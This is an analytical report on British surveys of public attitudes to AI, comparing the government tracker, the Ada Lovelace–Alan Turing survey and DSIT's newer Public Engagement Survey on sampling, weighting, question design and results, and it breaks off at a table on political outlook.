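# British surveys of public attitudes to AI by the government, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute

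## Who runs the surveys and how they choose respondents

Two series of surveys supply much of the evidence on what people in Britain think of artificial intelligence. The government ran the Public Attitudes to Data and AI survey (the tracker) in four rounds, or waves, between 2021 and 2024. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran "How do people feel about AI?" (the Ada–Turing survey), with interviews in late 2022 and late 2024. Both became part of the debate over whether Britain needs an AI law. The two series used different recruitment methods and questions, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

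### The government's unit

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which the government set up in 2018 to work on responsible uses of data and AI, launched the tracker in early 2022. CDEI argued at the time that without public trust, organisations would hesitate to invest in data-driven products and citizens would be wary of sharing their data. It also called the tracker the first survey in the world to follow attitudes to data and AI over time.

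The unit still belonged to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport at the end of the 2022–23 financial year, as the minister Ian Murray (2025) told Parliament in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*. By December 2023 it was working within the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It changed its name on 6 February 2024. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (2024), as it became, said the new name highlighted its role in helping organisations to adopt AI responsibly. Its remit stayed the same, according to Murray.

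DSIT broke up the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in January 2025. In a farewell post, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), the unit said that its public attitudes team was moving to DSIT's Digital Inclusion team and its other staff to the Government Digital Service and a new AI Opportunities Unit. A month earlier, officials were still planning how to rotate questions in future waves, according to DSIT's report on the fourth and most recent wave, *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024).

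In July 2026 a new prime minister closed DSIT and moved digital inclusion to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, according to the Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to 'rewire government' on first day*. The public attitudes team presumably moved with it, which would put it back in a department with the same name as the one it left in 2023. AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*.

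Days before the closure, DSIT (2026) published the first results of a much larger Public Engagement Survey, which had about 30,700 respondents from randomly chosen addresses and included some questions on AI. The new series does not extend the tracker's trend lines.

Sylvie Hobden, who headed CDEI's public attitudes team in late 2023, and Dea Begaj presented the third wave to the public in *The tide is changing* (2023). A contractor, the research company Savanta, conducted the interviews. For the fourth wave, two other firms supplied respondents, Cint for the online sample and TeamSearch for the telephone sample.

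### The two institutes

The Nuffield Foundation, an independent charitable trust, established the Ada Lovelace Institute in early 2018 and funds it. The institute's stated mission is to make data and AI "work for people and society". The Alan Turing Institute, founded in 2015 and headquartered at the British Library, is the national institute for data science and AI. It was one of the bodies that helped Nuffield set up the Ada Lovelace Institute, its partner on the survey.

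*How do people feel about AI?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's report on the first wave, came out in 2023. Helen Margetts, Florence Enock and Miranda Cross wrote it for the Turing, with Aidan Peppin, Roshni Modhvadia, Anna Colom, Andrew Strait and Octavia Reeve for Ada. Strait was an associate director at Ada, and Colom led its research on public participation. Three survey methodologists at the London School of Economics, Patrick Sturgis, Katya Kostadintcheva and Oriol Bosch-Jover, also contributed substantially. A grant from the Turing and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a public funder, funded the work.

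Modhvadia is the first author of the second wave, followed by Tvesha Sippy of the Turing, Octavia Field Reid of Ada, and Margetts. That wave was part of Public Voices in AI, a project that received funding from UK Research and Innovation, the state's main research funder. Modhvadia was still at Ada in October 2025, as a senior researcher. In July 2025, Sippy was at the Turing and Margetts was at both the Turing and the Oxford Internet Institute, according to a chapter on AI and political attitudes that they wrote with colleagues (Sippy, Margetts et al., 2025).

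Both sets of sponsors have an interest in the answers. The government's unit existed to encourage responsible adoption of AI, and the 2023 Ada–Turing report urged policymakers to consider an independent regulator. Readers can check the work, though. CDEI deposited the tracker's data with the UK Data Service, a public archive, and the Ada–Turing team put its own on the code-sharing site GitHub. The two teams also knew each other's work. In the Scottish AI Alliance's *The Public and AI*, a podcast of late 2023, Colom described collaborating with Hobden's team to make sense of the different findings.

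### Volunteers, and people drawn at random

Savanta took the tracker's online respondents from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys for small payments. According to CDEI's user guide to the first wave, panellists joined through e-mail offers, newsletters and social media, or while registering for something else. Savanta set quotas in advance for men and women of each age, and for people from each region, ethnic group and social grade, then sought panellists to fill them.

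The result resembles the adult population of the United Kingdom on those traits. On everything else it resembles whoever joins survey panels. A 70-year-old who answers paid questionnaires online fills the same slot as a 70-year-old who avoids computers, and the two may well think differently about AI. (Data quality is a smaller worry, but a real one. CDEI threw out seven first-wave respondents whose recorded age was 100, on the reasoning that so many centenarians had to be input errors.)

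CDEI acknowledged that online panels miss people who do not use the internet, and that this matters especially in a survey about data and AI. To address this, it added a separate telephone sample of about 200 people to each wave of its tracker, and called this group the "digitally disengaged". In the fourth wave, people qualified for the group if they agreed with at least three of five statements, including "I don't tend to use email" and one about discomfort with tasks such as online banking.

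This second sample, interviewed by telephone, is only roughly representative. In the first wave, CDEI set no quotas and applied no weights, everyone in the sample was white, and most were much older than the online respondents. Sampling improved in later waves. For the fourth, Savanta matched the group to a profile of digitally excluded adults from a Financial Conduct Authority survey. DSIT still advised caution in comparing the telephone and online samples, because people may answer differently when they hear a question than when they read it. The telephone answers are not included in the main results.

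The tracker's headline figures for "UK adults" therefore describe adults who are online. DSIT's newer survey found that 95% of adults had used the internet in the previous three months, but only 46% of those aged 85 or over. Suppose 40% of online adults hold some view. The figure for all adults would then be between 38%, if no offline adults held it, and 43%, if all of them did. Leaving out offline adults is therefore a serious problem for figures on the very old but has a modest effect on the total. A larger doubt is that most online adults would never join a survey panel, and telephone interviews with the digitally disengaged do not address this.

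The Ada–Turing team used random-probability panels. These are also standing pools of respondents, but nobody can volunteer for one. The usual method, which Ipsos' *What the UK thinks about AI* describes for the company's own panel, is to send letters to randomly selected addresses inviting the people there to join. In 2022 the team used a panel run by the research company Kantar, which sorted its nearly 25,000 active members by sex, age, education and region and drew a random sample from the sorted list. In 2024 the team used the panel of the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen), which recruits people who have taken part in earlier random-sample studies such as the British Social Attitudes survey.

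Most respondents answered online. Those who had no internet access or preferred the telephone answered by phone. They made up about 6% of the sample in both waves, and their answers were included in the same results as everyone else's. This is the clearest advantage over the tracker, which treats its telephone respondents as a separate group.

Random selection does not eliminate self-selection, because people can still refuse. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* reports that 62% of the panel members it invited in 2024 completed the survey. That rate is high, but everyone invited had already agreed to take part in an earlier study and then to join the panel, and others had dropped out at both steps. Random selection does start from a known list, so NatCen knows whom it invited and who did not reply, whereas an opt-in panel has no record of the people who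 never saw its sign-up page.

The 2022 sample excluded Northern Ireland, while the 2024 sample covered the whole United Kingdom. The 2022 sample was also too small for researchers to conclude much about ethnic minorities. It included 90 Black respondents, and each person was asked about only half or so of the uses of AI, so roughly 45 Black respondents answered questions on any one use. The team chose not to report differences between minority groups. In *How do people feel about AI?*, a 2025 talk on the two datasets, Modhvadia described the problem as voices "getting lost" in a nationally representative sample. For the 2024 wave, the team deliberately recruited more Black and Asian people, people on low incomes and people with weak digital skills than their shares of the population would give.

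### Weighting and margin of error

Oversampling would distort the national result if every answer counted equally. Weighting corrects for this by counting some answers more than others, so that the sample matches official statistics. For the tracker's fourth wave, Savanta interviewed 530 people in Northern Ireland, far more than its share of the population, so that DSIT could report on it separately. In the UK-wide figures, those 530 count as 137 people, or about a quarter each, and the 491 Londoners count as 656, or 1.3 each. To match several traits at once, Savanta's software adjusts the weights for one trait at a time and repeats the cycle until the sample matches on all of them.

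Weighting can make up for having too few respondents from a group only if those who answered think like those who did not. In the 2022 Ada–Turing sample, 283 respondents without any qualifications counted as 443 after weighting. The team removed one respondent who gave their sex as "other", because a single person would have carried a very large weight. Weighting also cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured, such as a liking for technology that draws people to online panels.

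A margin of error is the range within which a result would normally vary by the chance of sampling alone. For a simple random sample of $n$ people, of whom a share $p$ gives some answer, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At $p = 50\%$ this comes to about 1.5 percentage points for 4,000 people, 7 points for 200 and nearly 15 for 45. A telephone result from the tracker can therefore move by several points between waves even if opinion hasn't changed. A comparison of two waves includes the uncertainty of both, so with well over 4,000 online respondents in each, a change has to exceed roughly 2 points to be distinguishable from sampling error. Uneven weights widen all these margins a little. In the tracker's fourth wave, the regional weights alone reduce the precision of 4,947 online interviews to that of about 4,350.

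The formula assumes random selection. It suits the Ada–Turing survey reasonably well, but for the tracker's online sample it gives only a rough estimate of noise and doesn't measure how far panel members differ from everyone else. The tracker is more reliable for trends. If its panel leans towards technology enthusiasts by the same amount each year, the lean shifts every wave's results equally and doesn't affect comparisons between waves. CDEI kept the method constant over the first three waves to allow such comparisons.

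### One question about AI, or many about its uses

The other big difference is what the surveys showed respondents. Many surveys ask how people feel about AI and offer a single scale from bad to good. The Ada–Turing team thought this produced unclear answers, mainly because few people are sure what the word covers. In its 2023 report, the team cited the tracker's second wave, in which 13% of respondents said they could give a full explanation of AI. If one person is picturing a chatbot and another an armed robot, the average of their answers doesn't represent either person's opinion.

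The team gave respondents a short definition of AI and then described each use, meaning one specific application, such as estimating the risk of cancer from a scan. For each use, respondents said whether they had heard of it, how beneficial they thought it was and, separately, how concerned they were about it. Separate questions let people report both hope and worry, which a single scale would make them combine into one answer. Colom said on the Scottish AI Alliance's podcast that the uses of AI differ too much for questions about "one AI" to give helpful answers. The 2022 results support this view, as 88% of respondents called cancer detection beneficial and 72% were concerned about driverless cars.

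One drawback of this approach is that the number of uses people favour depends on which uses the researchers list, and a list goes out of date. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after the 2022 interviews began, and general-purpose chatbots were not among the 17 uses. Another is that adding up views on separate uses doesn't show what people expect AI to do to society as a whole. The tracker has a question on that, with a scale from 0 to 10. It also has questions on particular areas such as healthcare and policing, so the two series differ here mainly in emphasis.

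For its questions on regulation, the Ada–Turing team asked respondents what would make them more comfortable with "AI technologies" and who should be responsible for ensuring that AI is used safely, without referring to any particular use. Respondents had just considered a series of specific examples, so they probably had a more concrete idea of what "AI" meant than people do in an ordinary opinion poll. But the team's own objection to asking about AI in general still applies to these answers.

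## The government tracker, 2021 to 2024

The table gives the size and dates of the online and telephone samples in each wave of the tracker. DSIT now publishes the reports on all four waves.

| Wave | Online interviews | Online fieldwork | Telephone interviews | Telephone fieldwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,250 | 29 Nov–20 Dec 2021 | 200 | 15 Dec 2021–14 Jan 2022 |
| 2 | 4,320 | 27 June–18 July 2022 | 200 | 1–20 July 2022 |
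| 3 | 4,225 | 11–23 Aug 2023 | 209 | 15 Aug–7 Sept 2023 |
| 4 | 4,947 | 15 July–16 Aug 2024 | 200 | 15 July–12 Aug 2024 |

Cint supplied the online respondents for the second, third and fourth waves. According to DSIT's report on the second wave, Savanta excluded anyone who had taken part in the first, because they might have learned something about the subject from the earlier questions.

The fourth sample is larger because Savanta oversampled Wales and Scotland as well as Northern Ireland. It reached just over 500 people in each, compared with 205, 336 and 109 a year earlier. Samples of that size make differences of about 6 points detectable. For example, 33% of people in Scotland and Wales expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 40% in England and Northern Ireland.

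The telephone series effectively starts in 2022, when CDEI replaced three of the five statements used to decide who qualified for a telephone interview and began weighting the answers.

### What people know and how they feel

The table gives the main AI results for online respondents, in per cent. A dash means the report for that wave has no comparable figure.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
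| Had heard of AI | 90 | 89 | 95 | 96 |
| Could explain it at least partly | 63 | 56 | 66 | 71 |
| Could explain it in detail | 13 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Used chatbots at least monthly in private life | – | – | 34 | 40 |
| Expected AI to be good for healthcare | – | 57 | 51 | 52 |
| Expected AI to be bad for their job opportunities | – | 34 | 43 | 40 |

ChatGPT came out between the second and third waves, which probably explains much of the rise from 56% to 66% in the share of people who could explain AI. But 2022 was a low point, and the gain over the whole series was 8 points. The Ada–Turing team's figure of 13% for people able to explain AI fully comes from 2021, and the share in the second wave was 10%. Awareness rose faster among the digitally disengaged, from about 65% in 2022 to 85% in 2024.

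These are people's own claims about their knowledge, and some people overstate what they know. In the first wave, CDEI asked whether respondents understood "neural turbines", a term it had made up. According to DSIT's report on that wave, men, Londoners and people under 45 were more likely than others to say they understood it. Men were also more likely than women to say they could explain AI (70% against 56%), and in 2024 Londoners and young adults claimed the most detailed knowledge of it. Differences in confidence may therefore explain some of the apparent gap in understanding.

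CDEI also asked everyone who had heard of AI for one word that best represented how they felt about it. "Scary" was the most common answer in each of the last three waves. About 9% of those who gave a usable answer wrote it in 2022, 12% in 2023 and 14% in 2024. "Worried" rose from 5% to 9% over the same period, while "robot" fell from 7% to 3%. "Good" also rose between 2023 and 2024, but only from 53 people to 116.

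Some people found AI frightening but still expected it to do good. Among respondents who were very optimistic about its effect on society in 2023, more wrote "scary" than "interest" or "excited". AI was not a pressing worry for most people in 2022, when 2% named the use of data and AI as one of the most important issues facing the country and 57% named the economy.

### Expected benefits and risks

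In 2021 CDEI asked people how comfortable they would be with AI supporting particular decisions under human supervision. About 60% were comfortable with AI helping to rank search results or to decide which patients to refer for cancer treatment, but only 38% were comfortable with it helping to decide which prisoners to release early.

Later waves asked what effect AI would have on different areas of life. According to DSIT's report on the fourth wave, 54% of respondents expected a positive effect on climate monitoring, 52% on healthcare, 49% on preventing and detecting crime, 41% on education and 40% on the quality of public services. Respondents were most pessimistic about the trustworthiness of online news, where 44% expected a negative effect, and job opportunities for themselves and their families, where 40% did.

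Expectations worsened between 2022 and 2023. The share who thought AI would be good for their job opportunities fell from 33% to 22%, and the share who thought it would make everyday tasks easier fell from 59% to 52%. People were evenly split on AI's effect on fair treatment in 2022, but in 2023 only 22% were positive and 31% were negative. Answers to the questions that DSIT repeated after 2023 hardly changed.

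The tracker's most direct evidence on loss of control comes from the third wave. The question began, "Some people have suggested that there may be risks to society", and then asked which items on a list "represent the greatest risks from the use of AI in society". Respondents could choose up to three. DSIT's report on that wave gives these results:

- AI taking people's jobs: 45%
- loss of human creativity and problem-solving: 35%
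- humans losing control of AI: 34%
- cyber-crime and terrorism: 23%
- decisions that humans can't understand or explain: 23%
- bias and unfair outcomes: 14%

DSIT's infographic gives the wording of the option on control as "Humans will lose control of AI". The 34% who picked it ranked it among the three greatest risks, but didn't necessarily believe it would happen. Some of the other 66% may also worry about it, but worry more about three other things. CDEI thought news coverage of existential risk in the preceding months had probably raised the share who picked it. DSIT asked the question again in 2024, with extra options on personal data and energy use, but its report doesn't discuss the answers.

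On regulation, CDEI asked respondents to choose up to three areas that governments should "carefully manage" so that the use of AI "does not lead to negative outcomes for users". Policing and healthcare tied for first place in 2022, at 31% each. In 2024 the leading answers were healthcare (29%), the military (26%) and banking and finance (25%). DSIT suggested that declines since 2022 for healthcare, the police and social care might reflect growing confidence in how AI is governed there. That reading is weak because respondents could choose only three areas, so someone who became more worried about banks might drop healthcare even if they wanted it regulated as much as before. The question also presupposes that governments should manage AI, so the answers show people's priorities for regulation but not how many support it.

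### The apparent swing of 2024

In 2023, 14% of online respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on society, 25% expected a negative one and 58% were neutral. In 2024, 43% were positive, 33% negative and 20% neutral. Compared directly, these figures suggest that the share of optimists roughly tripled in a year.

The question's wording barely changed, so it can't explain this. In both years respondents rated AI's impact "overall on society" from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive), and in 2024 DSIT added a second rating, for the impact on "you personally". But the grouping of the scores did change. The third-wave report counted only 8 to 10 as positive and 4 to 7 as neutral, while the fourth counted 6 to 10 as positive and only 5 as neutral.

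The reports don't give the share for every score, but it is possible to check whether one set of answers could have produced both results. It could:

| Score | Label in 2023 | Label in 2024 | Share that fits both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Negative | Negative | 25% |
| 4 | Neutral | Negative | 8% |
| 5 | Neutral | Neutral | 20% |
| 6–7 | Neutral | Positive | 29% |
| 8–10 | Positive | Positive | 14% |

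Under the 2024 labels, these shares give exactly the published 43%, 20% and 33%. Under the 2023 labels, they give 14%, 57% and 25%, one point away from the published result. Opinion may therefore not have changed at all. It could have shifted a little within the groups, but a large shift is unlikely because answers on healthcare, education and jobs barely changed.

The telephone sample shows how much regrouping answers can change the results. In the third-wave report, 3% of the digitally disengaged were negative in 2022 and 68% were neutral, which leaves at most 29% positive. The fourth-wave report gives 64% positive for the same people in the same year, presumably because DSIT applied the new labels to the old answers.

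DSIT disclosed the change in a footnote and described it as slight. Opinion on this question shifted earlier, between 2022 and 2023, when the negative share rose by 4 or 5 points and the grouping stayed the same.

### The data-sharing experiment

In the fourth wave, Savanta showed each online respondent six pairs of imaginary data-sharing arrangements and required them to choose the one they preferred from each pair, even if they disliked both. Every arrangement had four parts: an organisation that shares personal data, an organisation that receives it, a purpose and a safeguard. For example, a respondent might have to choose between schools passing data to the police to help them measure the quality of their work, with access ending when the project ends, and the NHS passing data to a local authority to improve people's experience of its services, with the public able to veto certain uses.

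Researchers call this a conjoint experiment. The parts vary from pair to pair, so they can work out from the choices how much each part matters. Savanta estimated each respondent's score, or utility, for every option. One person's six choices are too few to estimate their scores, so the statistical model also uses the choices of the whole sample.

DSIT doesn't print its formula for importance. The standard one compares, for each part, the gap between a person's favourite and least favourite options:

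$$\text{importance of part } a = \frac{\max_j u_{aj} - \min_j u_{aj}}{\sum_b \left(\max_j u_{bj} - \min_j u_{bj}\right)}$$

Here $u_{aj}$ is the person's utility for option $j$ of part $a$, and the sum runs over all four parts. Suppose someone's utilities span 6 points for the receiving organisation, 4 for the sharing organisation and 1 each for the purpose and the safeguard. The receiving organisation then has an importance of 6 out of 12, or 50%. The overall result is the average across respondents.

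In the fourth wave, the organisation receiving the data accounted for 39% of respondents' decision between data-sharing arrangements, the organisation sharing it for about 34%, the safeguard for 15% and the purpose for 12%. Respondents chose arrangements in which the NHS received the data about 76% of the time, and those in which big technology companies received it about 30% of the time; chance alone would give 50%. No safeguard moved choices more than about 3 points from 50%.

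The 2024 result shows that people care more about who handles their data than about which of several reasonable safeguards applies. It doesn't show that they don't care about safeguards, because a factor's measured importance depends on the options listed for it. The organisations ranged from the NHS to big technology companies, but all five safeguards offered some protection or openness. In the first wave's experiment, one option was to have no rules at all, and respondents were much less willing to share their data on those terms. DSIT also noted that it had described the purposes only in general terms, which may have made them seem less important.

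The finding on anonymity has a more serious problem. Savanta told half the respondents that all the data would be anonymous and the other half that it would all be identifiable. The importance figures were almost the same for both groups, and DSIT concluded that anonymity matters less than who is involved. But respondents always compared two anonymous arrangements or two identifiable ones, so nobody could choose anonymity over identifiability. The second wave's experiment did offer that choice, and there identifiability mattered more than transparency or the review process. The 2024 design could still detect whether anonymity changed how people ranked organisations, and schools did noticeably worse as a source when the data was identifiable.

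The third wave applied the same method to AI. Without safeguards, what AI was used for accounted for 61% of the decision, its risks for 24% and its benefits for 15%. People favoured detecting cancer from X-rays and disliked having AI mark homework or assess whether someone would fail to repay a loan. This supports the Ada–Turing team's decision to ask about specific uses. Safeguards again made some difference, as the risk of stolen personal information put people off less when it came with a promise to keep the information secure.

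### Trust in organisations

In 2024, online respondents trusted the NHS most to act in people's best interest, at 85%, followed by academic researchers at 76%. Government was near the bottom at 38%, just above social media companies at 33%.

Trust in government was 31% in 2023. The rise in 2024 is well outside sampling error, but fieldwork began less than two weeks after a general election that changed the party in power, so respondents were judging a different government. Trust also only returned to near its 2021 level of 40%.

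| Trust to act in people's best interest, 2024 | Online | Digitally disengaged |
|---|---|---|
| NHS | 85% | 80% |
| Academic researchers | 76% | 42% |
| Pharmaceutical researchers | 68% | 38% |
| Government | 38% | 22% |
| Social media companies | 33% | 6% |

Part of the gap between the two groups may come from differences in the questions. Since 2022, interviewers have asked telephone respondents only whether they trust or distrust each organisation, while online respondents choose a degree of trust. Someone with no opinion of academic researchers might choose "somewhat" online but decline to take a side on the phone. This is unlikely to explain the whole 34-point gap on academics, since the gap for the NHS is only 5 points. The gap may be larger for academics because nearly everyone deals with the NHS, whereas many digitally disengaged people have never had reason to form a view of university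 researchers.

### The Public Engagement Survey

DSIT's page for the fourth wave describes the tracker as annual, so a fifth wave would have been due in the summer of 2025. DSIT has not published one. Its Public Engagement Survey of 2025/26 covers some of the same topics with a much stronger sample.

The research company Verian, named as the contractor in DSIT's paper questionnaire, ran the survey from November 2025 to March 2026. It drew 83,694 addresses at random from the Royal Mail's list and invited up to four people aged 16 or over at each to respond online or on paper, so people without internet access could take part. Nobody had to belong to a survey panel. An estimated 21% of the adults at those addresses responded, so non-response could bias the results. DSIT publishes the results as official statistics, which must follow a statutory code of practice.

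DSIT found that 97% of adults had heard of AI and 59% had used generative AI in the previous three months. Use ranged from at least three-quarters of those under 45 to 8% of those aged 85 or over. The most common perceived benefits were easier access to information or advice (47%) and freeing up people's time (45%). Concerns were more widespread, with 74% worried about inaccurate information, 69% about privacy and security, and 63% about job losses. 3% had no concerns.

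The survey also measured support for legislation, which the tracker's reports had not covered. Respondents said how far they agreed that government legislation was needed for four purposes. 80% agreed that it was needed to make AI systems safer, 78% to improve transparency about how developers build them, 71% to reduce bias, and 71% to prevent AI from replacing jobs. Agree-or-disagree questions tend to attract agreement, and these mentioned no drawbacks to legislation. But 59% strongly agreed that legislation was needed for safety, so the support is probably real, though its exact level is uncertain.

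The new survey can't continue the tracker's series because it uses a different sampling method, a younger minimum age and many different questions. For example, 63% of its respondents named job losses as a risk, against 45% in the tracker's third wave, but tracker respondents could pick only three risks. The scale for AI's impact on society now runs from 1 to 10, so it has no exact midpoint. In the new survey 58% chose a score from 4 to 7, the same share as in the tracker in 2023, but the match means little because the scales and sampling methods differ.

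The tracker and the new survey differ too much to be treated as one series, even on questions with nearly identical wording. In the tracker's fourth wave, 44% agreed that collecting and analysing data is good for society, compared with 64% in the new survey. Opinion is unlikely to have risen by 20 points in under two years, and the new respondents were not more favourable on every question. Only 18% trusted social media companies to keep personal data safe, compared with at least 30% in the tracker. DSIT treats 2025/26 as the first year of a new series and plans to report changes only from later rounds of the new survey.

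## The Ada–Turing survey, 2022 and 2024

The two waves of the Ada–Turing survey differed in both their samples and their lists of AI uses.

| | 2022 wave | 2024 wave |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 4,010 | 3,513 |
| Area | Great Britain | United Kingdom |
| Panel | Kantar | NatCen |
| Fieldwork | November–December 2022 | 25 October–24 November 2024 |
| AI uses in the questionnaire | 17 | 8 |
| AI uses shown to each person | 9 | 8 |

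In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute wanted to keep the survey to about 20 minutes, so they split the list of AI uses among respondents. Everyone considered facial recognition for unlocking a phone. Each person then saw eight more uses, mostly one from each of several pairs, such as driverless cars and autonomous weapons. Results for most uses therefore come from about 2,000 people, with a margin of error of roughly 2 points before weighting. Everyone answered the questions on regulation. The first wave mostly records opinion from before the surge of interest in chatbots that followed ChatGPT's release.

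In 2024 all respondents answered questions about every use, which gave larger samples for each one but limited the survey to eight uses. Six came from the first wave: cancer detection, loan assessments, welfare assessments, facial recognition in policing, robotic care assistants and driverless cars. The two new ones were mental health chatbots and general-purpose large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT. Autonomous weapons, which concerned 71% of respondents in 2022, were not included. Neither report gives results on humans losing control of AI, which the tracker covered in 2023.

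The second sample included 1,319 people on low incomes (household income of £1,500 a month or less, adjusted for household size), 962 with low digital skills, 433 Asian people and 198 Black people. The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute had wanted at least 380 Black respondents. They had compared nine survey providers and chosen NatCen as the best able to reach minority groups, but its panel had only 353 Black members. They invited all of them, and 198 responded. The institutes also think the sample still has too few people with weak digital skills. Only 73 respondents were aged 18 to 24, so a result for that age group could be off by 11 percentage points.

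### The net benefit score

The team scored each respondent's ratings of benefit and concern from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("very") and subtracted concern from benefit. Someone who called robotic care assistants "very beneficial" (3) but was "somewhat concerned" about them (2) would have a net benefit score of

$$3 - 2 = +1$$

Scores run from −3 to +3. The published figure for each use is the average across respondents, and a positive average means benefit outweighs concern.

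The score is a convenient summary, but it loses information. A person who finds a use both very beneficial and very concerning scores 0, as does a person who sees no benefit and has no concern, though the first might want strict rules and the second might not care. Subtracting concern from benefit also assumes that one step of concern cancels one step of benefit.

People who answer "don't know" to either question have no score, which matters most for unfamiliar uses. *BSA 42* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025), a chapter on political outlook in NatCen's British Social Attitudes report, gives the number of people behind each score in the 2024 data. Among its left-wing and right-wing respondents, about 5% had no score for facial recognition in policing, compared with 23% for LLMs.

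### Benefits and concerns

In 2022, benefit outweighed concern for 10 of the 17 uses. Cancer detection had the highest score, at +1.58, and facial recognition in policing scored +1.23. Concern outweighed benefit for five uses: driverless cars, autonomous weapons, job application screening, and targeted advertising for products and for political parties. Welfare assessments and virtual healthcare assistants each scored +0.04, which the team treated as evenly balanced.

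The table shows results for six of the eight uses in 2024, in per cent.

| AI use | Had heard of it | Called it beneficial | Were concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 90 | 91 | 39 |
| General-purpose LLMs | 61 | 63 | 47 |
| Robotic care assistants | 24 | 55 | 58 |
| Assessing welfare eligibility | 18 | 47 | 59 |
| Driverless cars | 93 | 45 | 75 |
| Mental health chatbots | 25 | 36 | 63 |

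Many people thought a technology was beneficial and also had concerns about it. For police facial recognition, 91% thought it beneficial and 39% were concerned, so at least 30% must have held both views. For cancer detection, 86% saw a benefit and 64% worried that doctors would rely on the technology too heavily, so at least half held both views.

The table also shows that people rated technologies they had never heard of. Only 24% knew of robotic care assistants before the survey, yet 55% called them beneficial. Most of these opinions must come from the short description in the questionnaire, and its wording could sway the answers. In 2022, for example, the description of care assistants included the reassurance that a human carer "will be on-call if needed". The ratings are probably a fair guide to people's first reactions, but a weaker guide to how they would react to a real robot in a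 relative's nursing home.

In 2022, people who had heard of a use of AI in health, science, education or robotics tended to score it higher than people who had not. People who knew of targeted advertising were more negative about it, and graduates and people who felt well informed about technology were less favourable to facial recognition. In 2024, awareness went with higher scores for every use except LLMs and police facial recognition. These results don't show that information changes minds, because people who like technology may simply hear about more of it. They are evidence against the idea that concern comes only from ignorance.

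The second wave also asked about fraud, false information, deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos) and violent or hateful content online. The two institutes described these as AI-generated harms and reported that 67% of people had encountered at least one of them a few times or more. However, the questions covered content that may have been AI-generated, and at least 20% weren't sure whether what they had seen was AI-generated. The 67% is better read as the share of people who think they have encountered AI-generated content of this kind.

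### Ethnicity and income

In 2024, 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 39% of the public. The margin of error is about 7 points for the Black sample and 5 for the Asian sample, so both groups clearly differ from the public, but not clearly from each other. Black people were also more concerned than the public about welfare assessments (71% against 59%).

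Some 80% of Black people and 80% of Asian people thought LLMs beneficial, compared with 63% of the whole public. Both groups were also more likely than average to see benefits in mental health chatbots, robotic care assistants and driverless cars, so their distrust does not extend to AI in general. It seems to depend on who uses the technology and on whom they use it.

It is less certain whether ethnicity itself explains the scores. When the team's regression controlled for other traits, such as income, education and attitudes to technology, the lower scores among Black respondents were no longer statistically significant. Sippy and colleagues used different controls, including political outlook, and found that both Black and Asian respondents still gave police facial recognition significantly lower scores. There were fewer than 200 Black respondents, so a result like this can easily depend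 on which controls are used.

People on low incomes had lower net benefit scores for most uses, even after the team allowed for age, education, ethnicity and digital skills. For example, 48% of them thought robotic care assistants would be beneficial, compared with 55% of the public. Sippy and colleagues describe this group as more concerned about every use, but in the 2025 Ada–Turing report they were less concerned than the public about LLMs (42% compared with 47%). People with low digital skills were also less concerned about LLMs (38%), and only 41% saw a benefit in them. Their lower enthusiasm may come more from seeing little use for a chatbot than from fearing it.

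### Laws, regulators and explanations

The survey's most quoted result comes from a question about what, if anything, "would make you more comfortable with AI technologies being used". Respondents could tick any number of items on a list. The most popular was laws and regulations that would ban some uses and "guide the use of all AI technologies", which 62% ticked in 2022 and 72% in 2024. Procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision came second, with 59% in 2022 and 65% in 2024.

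Some accounts of this result have departed from the survey's wording. The summary of the 2023 report introduced the 62% with the sentence "The majority of people in Britain support regulation of AI." NatCen summarised the 2024 figure as 72% who "support laws regulating AI use". *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute's press release for the second wave, followed the question in its headline but also referred to "strong public demand for laws" in its text.

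The share of people who ticked the item, 72% in 2024, doesn't measure support for regulation. Some of them might feel safer with more laws but still think those laws would hold back innovation too much, and the list included no drawbacks. The 28% who didn't tick it aren't necessarily opponents of regulation either. Someone already comfortable with AI might favour laws without needing them for reassurance, and someone who wants no AI in public services might leave the box empty because no law would reassure them.

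Answers to more direct questions suggest that a majority does support regulation. The 2023 report cites a poll by the research company Public First in which 62% of about 2,000 adults supported a new government agency to regulate new AI models. (The matching percentage is a coincidence.) In the second Ada–Turing wave, 88% thought it important for the government or a regulator, and not companies alone, to be able to halt an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm to the public. That question is about regulation itself, but it is easy to agree with because it specifies serious harm and the alternative is to leave matters to companies. The result shows that very few people want companies to police themselves, but not how much regulation people would accept if it delayed a useful product.

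The questions on explanation did include a trade-off. Respondents were told that it may not always be possible to explain how an AI system made a decision, and then chose one of four statements. Only 10% in 2022 and 8% in 2024 chose the statement that the most accurate decision matters more than an explanation. The most popular answer in 2022, that humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them, rose from 31% to 37% in 2024.

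That answer doesn't resolve the dilemma, though, because the human could be less accurate than the machine. The question was also about AI decisions in general, and people seem to care less about explanations in medicine. In 2024, 54% worried that it would be hard to understand how AI reached decisions on loans or welfare, but only 41% worried about this for cancer detection.

### Political outlook

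Sippy and colleagues published their chapter in July 2025. It uses data from the second Ada–Turing wave, so its finding that 72% want the reassurance of laws does not independently confirm that survey's result. The chapter adds an analysis by political views. NatCen had already asked its panel the standard British Social Attitudes questions that place people on scales from left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian. The chapter compares the third of respondents at each end of each scale.

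| Net benefit score, 2024 | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
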